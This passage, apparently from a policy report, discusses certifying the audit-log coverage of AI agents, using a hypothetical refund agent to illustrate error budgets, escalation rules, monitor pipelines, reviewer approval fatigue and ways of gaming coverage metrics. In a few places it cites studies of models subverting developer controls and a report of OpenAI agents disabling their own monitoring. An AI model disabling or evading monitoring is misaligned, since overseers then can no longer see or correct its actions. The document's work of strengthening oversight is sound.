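| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
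| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

Some of the conclusions will depend on coverage, although none of these subjects is coverage itself. Apollo Research, for example, will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a tenth of the agents' activity were missing from the transcripts, as investigators estimated after the Hugging Face incident, finding no attempts in the rest would not rule out attempts in that tenth. A second METR study of OpenAI's monitors would be closer to a coverage check. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for a control assessment, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having "preliminarily agreed" to the work.

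Critics say the access OpenAI gives its assessors falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the four assessors are good choices doing valuable work, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

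OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. An approved list is a particular problem for anyone looking for unrecorded activity, because the company chooses who will describe its blind spots. Some limits are reasonable in a company that must guard its models against theft, but the refund agent's shop has much less to protect, and its certifier should insist on speaking privately with any engineer it chooses.

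### Who pays

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. A certifier with hundreds of customers could hardly work for free, and in most certification schemes the company being examined pays. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, allows payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, and calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

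A fixed fee may still not be enough, since a shop can choose a more lenient certifier next year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Still, a certification scheme could copy all of these changes by collecting the shops' fees and choosing the certifiers itself.

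### Confidentiality and redaction

METR has a proposal for "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks", but the public learns only what a company's agreements allow evaluators to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a METR review of part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They also say that they worked only from Anthropic's report, and a review of a company's document can't find activity that the document leaves out.

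OpenAI's new agreements are more specific. Apollo Research must accept redactions of confidential information, but it needn't accept the redaction of a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such conditions publicly an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on internal-only models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings.

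These terms would matter most to a coverage certificate when they affect the denominator. Suppose an engineer tells the certifier that a night-time script pays refunds without going through the gateway. Under Apollo Research's terms, the certifier couldn't publish this on her word alone, but it could look for the payments on the processor's statement and publish those. If the script only read customer addresses, there might be nothing outside the shop to confirm it.

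The shop could reasonably ask the certifier to withhold the script's name, the server it runs on and the customers affected. But the certifier shouldn't agree to withhold the number of actions the script took, or the fact that the coverage figure excludes them. If the shop insists, the certifier can refuse to issue the certificate, a stronger remedy than any OpenAI's four assessors have.

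## How can coverage be kept up after the certificate is issued?

The shop's logging could fail the week after the certifier issues a certificate. Engineers who run large online services have much the same problem. Google calls the work of keeping such services running site reliability engineering, and has published several books on its methods. Its teams set a reliability target, count failures as they happen, and agree in advance what to do if there are too many.

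### A budget of 1,000 missing records

The method starts with a service level indicator, which is a fraction much like coverage:

indicator = good events ÷ valid events

Google's *Implementing SLOs* divides the number of good events by the number of all events, while O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* divides by the number of valid events and advises engineers to exclude very few events. For the refund agent, the valid events are the in-scope actions, and the good events are those with an audit-grade record.

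A service level objective (SLO) sets a target for this indicator over a period, and the error budget is the share of failures that the target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) includes an example with almost the same numbers as the refund agent, in which a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors in a million requests over four weeks.

The window for counting lost records can follow the calendar or roll forward each day. Suppose the log fails for 26 minutes on 30 June and again on 2 July, losing about 600 records each time. The shop is within budget for both June and July if it counts by calendar month, but over budget if it counts over a rolling 30 days, because that window includes both failures and about 1,200 lost records. Google Cloud (2018) recommends the rolling window because the response to an outage then depends less on its date, but notes that some monitoring tools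 make the data hard to collect.

The running count can also miss failures. For software that processes streams of data, Google suggests comparing the number of records processed with the number that should have been, but warns that this comparison may leave out records the software did not detect because of a configuration mistake. A gateway that counts its own failures has the same weakness, so the shop should compare its log every day with outside records such as the card processor's. The running count then serves as an early warning, and the certifier's own sample remains the evidence for the certificate.

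### Burn rates and alerts

The simplest alert would go off whenever at least 0.1% of the last ten minutes' records were missing. The refund agent takes about 230 actions in ten minutes, so a single missing record would trigger the alert. A service could produce 144 such alerts a day and still meet its monthly target, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* points out, so engineers would soon learn to ignore them.

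Google prefers alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses its budget compared with the rate that would make the budget last exactly one window. At a burn rate of 1, the refund agent loses 0.1% of its records and the budget lasts 30 days. At 10, the budget lasts three days. If the log fails completely, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

To set an alert, an engineer chooses how much of the budget the service may lose before somebody hears about it. If the answer is 2% in one hour, and 30 days contain 720 hours, then

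burn rate = 2% × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4

At that rate, 1.44% of records go missing, which for the refund agent is about 20 an hour. Google's fullest example has four alerts:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Records lost by the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 20 | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 50 | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 100 | Ticket |
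| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 100 | Ticket |

A page interrupts an engineer at once, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. Each alert goes off only if the burn rate is too high over both its windows. The long window prevents a brief spike from triggering the alert, and the short one ends the alert soon after someone fixes the fault. Google combines several long windows because a single one can miss serious faults. If the only alert were set at a burn rate of 36, a fault with a burn rate of 35 would never trigger it, but would use up the month's budget in 20.5 hours. With the four alerts in the table, a complete failure of the refund agent's log would page an engineer after about 52 seconds.

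Burn rates work badly for rare actions. The refund agent takes only about 14 high-risk actions an hour, and a 99.99% minimum allows one missing record a month, so the first loss uses up the whole error budget. Google suggests adding artificial traffic to services with few requests. The certifier's planted refunds could also serve as this traffic, since one an hour might reveal that logging had stopped before many customers' refunds went unrecorded.

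For very high targets, Google advises making a complete failure unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. If the shop tried new logging software on 1% of conversations and the software lost every record of them, the loss would use up a 99.9% budget in about three days, instead of the 43 minutes it would take if the software were running on all conversations.

### What stops when the budget is spent

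Google regards an SLO as just another statistic unless the organisation has committed to acting on it. The commitment takes the form of an error budget policy. In Thurgood's example, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks must halt all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems. Thurgood says the policy halts changes because they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

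If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review of the causes and give at least one of the resulting fixes top priority, even if the budget has not run out. For the refund agent, 20% is 200 records, the number lost if the log fails for about nine minutes.

Google Cloud describes a less strict policy that blocks releases if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. The problems with long freezes are some reason for leniency. Google Cloud has seen developers keep writing features during a freeze, so that a backlog of untested changes goes out when it ends and several releases break.

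Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements go to the company's chief technology officer. That can work inside one company, but the refund agent's shop would be judging its own case, so the certifier should decide on exceptions and publish them. A failure at the shop's cloud provider might justify a longer deadline for repairs, but it shouldn't reduce the count, because an investigator lacks the record no matter who was at fault.

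Losing a certificate is a punishment in practice, although Thurgood writes that the policy is not meant as one. The threat of losing it gives the shop a reason to hide missing records.

### From warning to withdrawal

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for American federal agencies, sets out a four-step model for escalation in *ConMon Performance Management*. An agency first asks the provider to explain a problem, and can then require a formal plan to correct it. If that fails, the agency can suspend its authorisation of the service, and finally revoke it and move its data elsewhere. FedRAMP has treated this guidance as legacy material since June 2026, while it moves to new rules.

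Many of the suggested triggers are numerical. For example, leaving five serious vulnerabilities open for more than 30 days leads to a request for an explanation, and after 60 days to a corrective plan. A provider that manipulates its security scans or fails to report a known problem goes straight to a corrective plan. An official decides whether to suspend a provider, usually after hearing its reply, and none of the listed triggers leads to suspension automatically. The notice must state what the provider has to do to return to good standing.

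For the refund agent, a scheme with a single 99.9% threshold might work as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Stage | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 250 nonconforming actions in 30 days | The shop explains the cause to the certifier |
| Tighter inspection | 500 in 30 days | The shop makes only urgent fixes, and the certifier switches to tightened sampling |
| Suspension | More than 1,000 in 30 days, or a gap that the shop concealed | A public register lists the certificate as suspended |
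| Withdrawal | No repair within 90 days, or a second suspension within a year | The shop has to apply again as a new customer |

The first two stages come well before 1,000 missing records because a deployment past that count no longer meets the threshold, and the insurer is relying on a claim that has stopped being true. Concealing missing records leads to suspension at any count, so a shop that reports 300 is better off than one that hides them.

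The agent can keep running while its certificate is suspended. FedRAMP's guidance lets a federal agency decide whether to stop using a suspended service. The shop's insurer could exclude refund fraud from its cover until the certificate is reinstated, while customers still get their refunds.

The certifier should require evidence of a repair before lifting a suspension. If a 52-minute outage on 3 June loses 1,200 records, the rolling total of lost records stays above 1,000 until early July and then falls back within budget, even if nobody has fixed the cause. The certifier should therefore draw a new sample entirely from records made after the repair.

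An organization that has lost its certificate altogether could reapply under rules like those FedRAMP (2026) sets for new applicants. For most classes of certificate, those rules require the provider to have verified its own evidence within the past seven days and obtained an independent assessment within the past three months. An assessor may update an assessment up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed since.

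### Changes that need a fresh check

An alert goes off only after the shop has lost some records, so the certifier should check the riskiest changes in advance. Between ignoring changes and voiding the certificate after each one, as Tuan and Sanyal propose, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) offers a middle way, with four kinds of change:

- Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
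- Adaptive changes, such as a larger than normal software update, need notice within ten business days of completion.
- Transformative changes, such as replacing a critical supplier, need notice of the first plans 30 business days ahead and of the final plans ten business days ahead, with further reports afterwards.
- A move to a different class of certificate needs a new assessment.

In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and send the paperwork later. A provider under a corrective plan may have to delay its changes or get approval for them. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP's new rules also require certified providers to report quarterly.

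FedRAMP's categories are about the security of federal data, so a certifier of agents would have to sort changes by their likely effect on records.

| Change to the refund agent | What could go wrong with the records | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security patch | Usually nothing | None, but the shop notes the change |
| New model | The agent uses its tools differently or hands more work to helper agents | Notice, and a sample from the first few days |
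| New rule in the returns policy | The log lacks a field needed to check the rule | Review of the log format before the rule takes effect |
| New tool, login or permission | Actions bypass the gateway | Test before the agent uses it with customers |
| New gateway or logging software | Any record could go missing | Test beforehand, then a new batch for sampling |

A higher refund limit is a new permission, even though the software stays the same.

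FedRAMP counts adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change, which calls for notice afterwards, as long as no federal customer data reaches new services. The same rule seems reasonable for coverage if the gateway records every tool call, whichever model makes it. But if the new model can also write and run its own code, it might reach the shop's systems without going through the gateway, and the certifier should test for that before the model is added.

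Changes to the logging system deserve the most attention. The change that made OpenAI lose its audit events might have looked routine to anyone classifying it by its effect on customers.

### Error budgets for AI agents so far

*AgentSLA* (2025) reported that companies had no formal way to write service level agreements, the contracts that contain SLOs, for AI agents. It proposed a language for writing these agreements and a set of quality measures. Researchers and companies have since linked an agent's freedom to its remaining error budget.

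Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, define the budget as

*B* = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

Invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns all use up the agent's budget for failures. As the budget shrinks, the agent has to refer more decisions to people, and once it is gone, the company gives the agent no new powers. A refund agent, for example, might lose the right to pay refunds above £100 without approval once half its budget is gone. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run mechanisms like this at a very large company, but none of the three studies in their paper tests whether the rule prevents failures. The studies survey reported failures, available tools and public deployments.

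Microsoft has built a similar rule into open-source software, which automatically restricts an agent's capabilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy (mosiddi, 2026, *Agent Governance Toolkit*). Under this rule, the refund agent could commit up to 10,000 violations a month without triggering the restriction.

Google applies the idea to agents that repair its own systems. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, each action an agent proposes goes through a risk check that considers the remaining error budget, current incidents and the time of day. Google also gives agents more autonomy in stages, starting with actions that a person must approve.

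Other researchers treat further limits as budgets. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) includes money and human attention, since an agent can produce more work than anyone has time to check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes budgets as fixed points at which an agent must stop, escalate or undo its work, and lists missing evidence as one reason to stop.

These budgets mostly count an agent's mistakes or the resources it uses, while a coverage budget counts missing records. Missing records affect the count of mistakes, because a shop can't count mistakes that its log missed. Suppose the refund agent breaks policy in 12,000 of its million actions, and the log misses 3,000 of those violations but records every other action. The shop sees 9,000 violations in 997,000 actions, or 0.9%. Under a 1% limit the agent keeps its powers, although the true rate is 1.2%. A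 shop should therefore stop relying on its figures for mistakes once its coverage budget runs out.

### Where the reliability analogy fails

Engineering teams are meant to use their error budgets. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* presents the budget as a way to settle the conflict between developers, who want to release quickly, and the engineers responsible for stability. A team with budget left can take more risks, and users get new features in return for a few more errors. The shop could reasonably use some of its allowance in the same way, by updating the agent often and accepting that an update sometimes loses records. But if it switched off logging for 900 actions to save money, the customers and the insurer would bear the risk. A certifier should treat deliberate gaps as a breach of the certificate, however much budget is left.

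Error budgets also assume that one failure is about as bad as another, which is roughly true of failed page loads but not of missing records.

Users also notice when a website is down. Google has a system called Detectr that searches customers' complaints for outages its ordinary monitoring has missed, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that engineers learned of many outages mainly through it. But no customer will complain that looking up her order left no record, because she finds out only if something goes wrong and the shop can't explain it.

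Google engineers Falzone and Sloss (2024) reach a similar conclusion about some of the company's products in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. They write that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but they think Google needs "error budgets of zero" for privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulation. O'Reilly's book had already named pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the rule that 100% is the wrong target.

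Separate budgets for each risk group solve part of the problem. Google already groups requests into classes, with a target of 99.99% for critical ones such as logging in and 99% for those whose failure users hardly notice. When a fault destroyed half of the refund agent's high-risk records, the shop lost about seven records an hour, a burn rate of 5 against a single budget for all actions. That rate is too low to page anyone under Google's four alerts. A ticket would appear after 14.4 hours, by which time the shop would have lost 100 high-risk records. With a separate budget of zero for that group, the first missing record would trigger an alert, probably within ten minutes, if the shop was continuously comparing its log with outside records.

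The zero budget governs the shop's own alerts, so it is compatible with a certificate that tolerates one missing payment record a month.

Separate budgets don't help with gaps that nobody has detected. Falzone and Sloss describe a 2021 incident in which software that trims unused computing capacity received wrong figures about a critical Google service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no alert. The service failed when the cut took effect.

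Falzone and Sloss call those weeks a hazard state, in which no loss has happened yet but the conditions for one are in place. A log that has silently stopped recording payments puts the shop in a similar state until the first disputed refund. To find such states in advance, Google's engineers now look for four ways a control can fail: it can be absent, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon. For the refund agent, these could be a refund with no record, a record without the card, a record written only after the money has gone, and a log that stops halfway through a payment.

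The certifier could cause each of these faults on purpose in a test copy of the agent and check whether the right person gets an alert. Telukunta and colleagues recommend drills like this for agents.

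## Why can coverage rise while oversight gets no better?

Even if the refund agent's log records every action, it does little good until somebody reads it, recognises a problem and acts on it. A coverage figure can therefore be accurate and still be a poor measure of how well the shop oversees its agent. The figure can also become less informative once a certificate depends on it, because the shop then has a reason to raise it in the easiest way available.

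### From a record to a response

Suppose again that 500 of the refund agent's million monthly actions are harmful. The shop records 99.9% of them, and its monitor reads 95% of those records. The other rates in the table are invented.

| Step | Share that gets through | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The log records the action | 99.9% | 500 |
| The monitor reads the record | 95% | 475 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 380 |
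| The flag reaches a person | 70% | 266 |
| That person recognises the harm | 60% | 159 |
| Somebody acts in time | 90% | 143 |

Multiplying the six rates gives 28.7%, so the shop can truthfully report 99.9% recorded coverage while responding to fewer than three in ten harmful actions. If it raised recorded coverage to 99.99%, it would respond to one more harmful action about every eight months. If its reviewers recognised 70% instead of 60% of the harmful actions they saw, it would respond to about 24 more every month.

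The real result could be worse, because each rate has to be measured for harmful actions only. A monitor that reads 95% of all records may read a smaller share of the harmful ones, for the same reasons that unrecorded actions may be worse than average. But people can also find harm without the monitor. If a customer complains about a refund that the monitor missed, an audit-grade record is as useful to the investigator as if the monitor had flagged the refund.

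Flags often fail to reach a person because there are too many of them. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions it reads, it produces about 9,500 false alarms a month alongside the 380 real ones, so only one flag in 26 is real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 820 hours, or full-time work for five people. A team with one reviewer has to discard most of the flags automatically or let that person skim them. *Article 14 at runtime* counts both a review queue that flags every event and a log that nobody reads as failures of oversight.

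The GovAI study of monitors examines the same chain at AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. GovAI wants companies to publish the monitored share for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because otherwise the shares reviewed and escalated mean little.

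With those figures, an outsider could calculate the share of attacks that the company catches. If the monitor flags 80% of the attacks it reads, 70% of those flags reach a person, and reviewers escalate 60% of what they see, the company catches about 34% of the attacks its monitor reads. But the recommendations don't cover what happens after escalation, so the shop using the refund agent should also report how often an escalated case led it to stop the agent, recover the money or tell the customer.

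OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that its employees flagged independently, but GovAI also finds this kind of evidence unconvincing. If employees notice only the ten most obvious cases in 100, a monitor that catches those ten could still miss the other 90. An estimate based on two logs has the same problem if the logs tend to miss the same actions.

The delay matters because many actions are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its documentation for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. If the shop's monitor flags a stolen refund two days late, the refund counts as monitored and flagged, but the thief may have spent the money.

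### Reviewers who approve almost everything

People asked to approve one request after another gradually stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requested steps are probably harmless. More worryingly, 62% of users had at some point either turned off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

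Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who took part in a coding study without being told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

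All 1,053 commands went to a person for a decision, so reviewed coverage was 100%, but the reviewers stopped about one in seven.

Combining the two safeguards would hardly have helped. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding a person to every decision would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those commands.

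The 13.6% figure warrants caution. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most manual approvals with its own automated check, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

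A manager who has to answer for the refunds she approves would probably do better than a tester with nothing at stake, though perhaps not after reviewing fifty refunds in a day. Asking her less often may help. When Claude Code presented a whole plan instead of a single step, users rejected 39% of the plans. They may have rejected many because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger, but they evidently read them. If the shop lowered its approval limit from £200 to £20, reviewed coverage would rise, but the manager might well miss more of the large bad refunds.

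### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. It goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. When no certificate depends on coverage, a shop with 99.9% coverage probably has careful engineers, and an insurer could reasonably infer that they are careful about other things too. Once the insurer gives a discount for 99.9%, careless shops will also find ways to reach it, and coverage becomes weaker evidence of care.

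Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen.

The regressional variant arises because a measure never matches the goal perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. An insurer that picks the vendor with the highest coverage out of fifty will tend to pick one with a lucky sample or unusually easy work. The insurer can correct for this by assuming the best result partly reflects luck, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as the easiest to beat.

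In the extremal variant, the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values. If the shop reviews 0.5% of the agent's actions at 30 seconds each, the work takes about 42 hours a month, and the reviewer probably notices some mistakes. Reviewing 1% would probably reveal more. But if the shop required her to review 100% in the same 42 hours, she would have 0.15 seconds for each action and would notice nothing.

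The causal variant occurs when two things go together only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained to get high scores from an automated scorer, uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scorer may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better. Good records and good oversight may likewise go together because careful management produces both. A shop that buys a logging product to get its certificate gets the records without the careful management that produces good oversight.

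Finally, in the adversarial variant, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* weren't capable of this, although the paper warned that later models might be. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents weakening oversight during ordinary tasks, so agents as well as operators can change the coverage figure.

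The damage from this varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such differences are fairly common, a very high score is more likely to come from the difference than from real quality.

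Coverage can't rise above 100%, so a theorem about pushing a measure ever higher applies to it only loosely, but the distinction between the weak and strong forms is still useful. If the shop spends money to raise coverage of order-status checks from 99.5% to 99.9%, it may catch no more fraud than before, which is the weak form. If it raises coverage by moving its only fraud investigator to the logging team, it will catch less fraud, which is the strong form.

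### Code coverage and bugs

Programmers have long used targets for test coverage, and researchers can measure how many bugs the tests miss. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five open-source Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random sets of three to 3,000 tests from those the programs' developers had written. They then used a tool to make thousands of small changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these artificial bugs each set caught.

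Test sets with higher coverage caught many more bugs. The rank correlation between coverage and bugs caught, which would be 1 if they always rose together, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But sets with higher coverage also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for a library that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for a program that reads and writes Microsoft documents.

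Stricter kinds of coverage, including one that closely resembles the MC/DC required for the most critical aircraft software, were hardly any better at predicting the number of bugs caught. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal code that needs more testing, but a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce effective tests. Their evidence is weaker for aviation because few of their random test sets reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a clear benefit.

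Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) to dispute the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that comparing random sets of the same size is misleading because programmers write tests to exercise parts of the program, and the number of tests follows from that. Holding the number fixed therefore removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. They also show that the correlations can be low for purely statistical reasons when nearly all the sets catch a bug, or nearly none do.

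Their own experiment used 231 real bugs. Tests chosen to increase coverage were more likely to catch a bug than the same number of tests chosen at random, so coverage does provide useful information. But when they cut sets of tests that caught a bug down to smaller sets that still had full coverage, many of the smaller sets no longer caught it. When they instead kept just enough tests to catch all the same artificial bugs, most of the smaller sets still caught the real one.

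The cutting-down experiment is the closest of these to what a certificate might encourage, since a company under pressure to save money would keep whatever counts toward the target and drop the rest. The shop using the refund agent might keep every field the certifier checks but delete the messages the model read before it acted. Coverage would stay at 99.9%, but an investigator would lose the evidence most likely to explain why the agent paid the wrong person.

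### A hospital target that saved lives

Targets can also do good despite distorting people's decisions. From 2004, England required hospitals to deal with 98% of emergency patients, later 95%, within four hours of arrival. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that this meant discharging, admitting or transferring them, and that managers could lose their jobs for missing the target. A doctor whose patient had been there for three hours and 50 minutes could therefore meet the target by admitting the patient to a ward, whether or not that was the best treatment.

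Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the target's effect using bunching, which compares the number of patients who leave just before the limit with the number expected without a limit. The target cut affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and their mortality fell by 14%.

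IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That is a relative fall of only about 3%, so the 14% figure presumably refers to deaths over a shorter period.

In a working paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared more and less seriously ill patients, and more and less crowded hospitals, and found strongly suggestive evidence that shorter waits saved lives. If so, the target worked because waiting is itself dangerous for emergency patients. The extra admissions, which look like gaming and cost money, don't seem to have been responsible.

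Some forms of coverage also serve their purpose directly. A missing payment record can stop an investigator from answering a customer's complaint, so having fewer missing records does some good even if the shop cares only about its certificate. By contrast, clicking "approve" has no value without judgement behind it. A target for recorded coverage therefore seems safer than a target for reviewed coverage.

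### Vaccination figures that somebody paid for

The hospital target rewarded a change that patients could feel, but a figure that nobody checks can improve without any real change. In the early 2000s Gavi, which funds vaccines in poorer countries, began paying governments based on how many additional children they reported vaccinating. *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (University of Washington, 2008) describes a study that compared official figures with household surveys. From 1999 to 2006, official coverage of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 81% to 90%, while coverage estimated from the surveys rose from 69% to 74%. Christopher Murray, one of the researchers, said that an incentive to over-report "will always exist with performance-based payments".

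*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) found evidence of such misreporting in several African countries. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes this result as a clear increase in over-reporting after the payments began. Sandefur and Glassman also found that some people running local services had misled their own governments, for example about the number of children in school. The refund agent's shop could be misled in the same way if the company that supplies its logging software exaggerated how well the software worked.

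The surveys aren't perfect either. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) points out that they may underestimate coverage because they rely partly on mothers' memories. Gavi replied that its payments had led to more children being vaccinated, and noted that the World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own estimates.

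The two sources already differed by 12 percentage points in 1999, so the payments can't explain most of the difference. But the difference grew to 16 points, and mothers' memories could explain that growth only if they had got worse.

### Five ways to raise the figure

A shop with 2,000 nonconforming actions in a million could raise its coverage from 99.8% to 99.9% and pass by adding harmless actions, without improving oversight. It may also have other ways to do this, depending on what caused the failures.

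| What the shop does | Reported coverage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Excludes the helper agent that examines photos of damaged goods, which took 20,000 actions and caused 1,500 of the failures | 99.95% recorded |
| Counts each batch as one action, when the 2,000 failures came from 100 batches of 20 | 99.99% recorded |
| Writes "in line with policy" in the blank reason field of 1,500 records | 99.95% recorded |
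| Adds a million harmless status checks | 99.9% recorded |
| Gives managers a button that approves everything in their queue | 100% of queued requests reviewed |

Some of these changes could be innocent. The shop might move the photo agent to another team, or give managers the button because they asked for it. A certifier therefore needs rules that work without proof of bad faith. It shouldn't expect them to work perfectly, since Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some forms of the problem unavoidable given the nature of metrics.

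**Fixed definitions** make it harder to exclude hard cases or merge actions. The certifier writes down the scope and the unit before the month begins, and any later change applies only from the next month. But the shop can still reassign work to staff. If it sends every disputed refund to a member of staff, those refunds legitimately leave the agent's scope, and the agent's coverage rises because only easy work remains. Fixed definitions also go out of date. When the shop, which has an interest in the outcome, connects a tool for loyalty points, the certifier has to decide whether moving 500 points counts as a payment.

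**Paired measures** expose padding and merging. The certifier publishes coverage with a second figure that changes if someone manipulates the first. Adding a million status checks would double the refund agent's average from five actions per conversation to ten, and merging actions would lower it. Publishing the number of failures also helps, because padding leaves it at 2,000. But the average might also fall because a new model needs fewer steps, so a change is a reason to ask questions, not grounds for failing the shop. The shop could also hide its padding by inventing conversations, unless the certifier gets the number of conversations from an outside source, such as the email provider.

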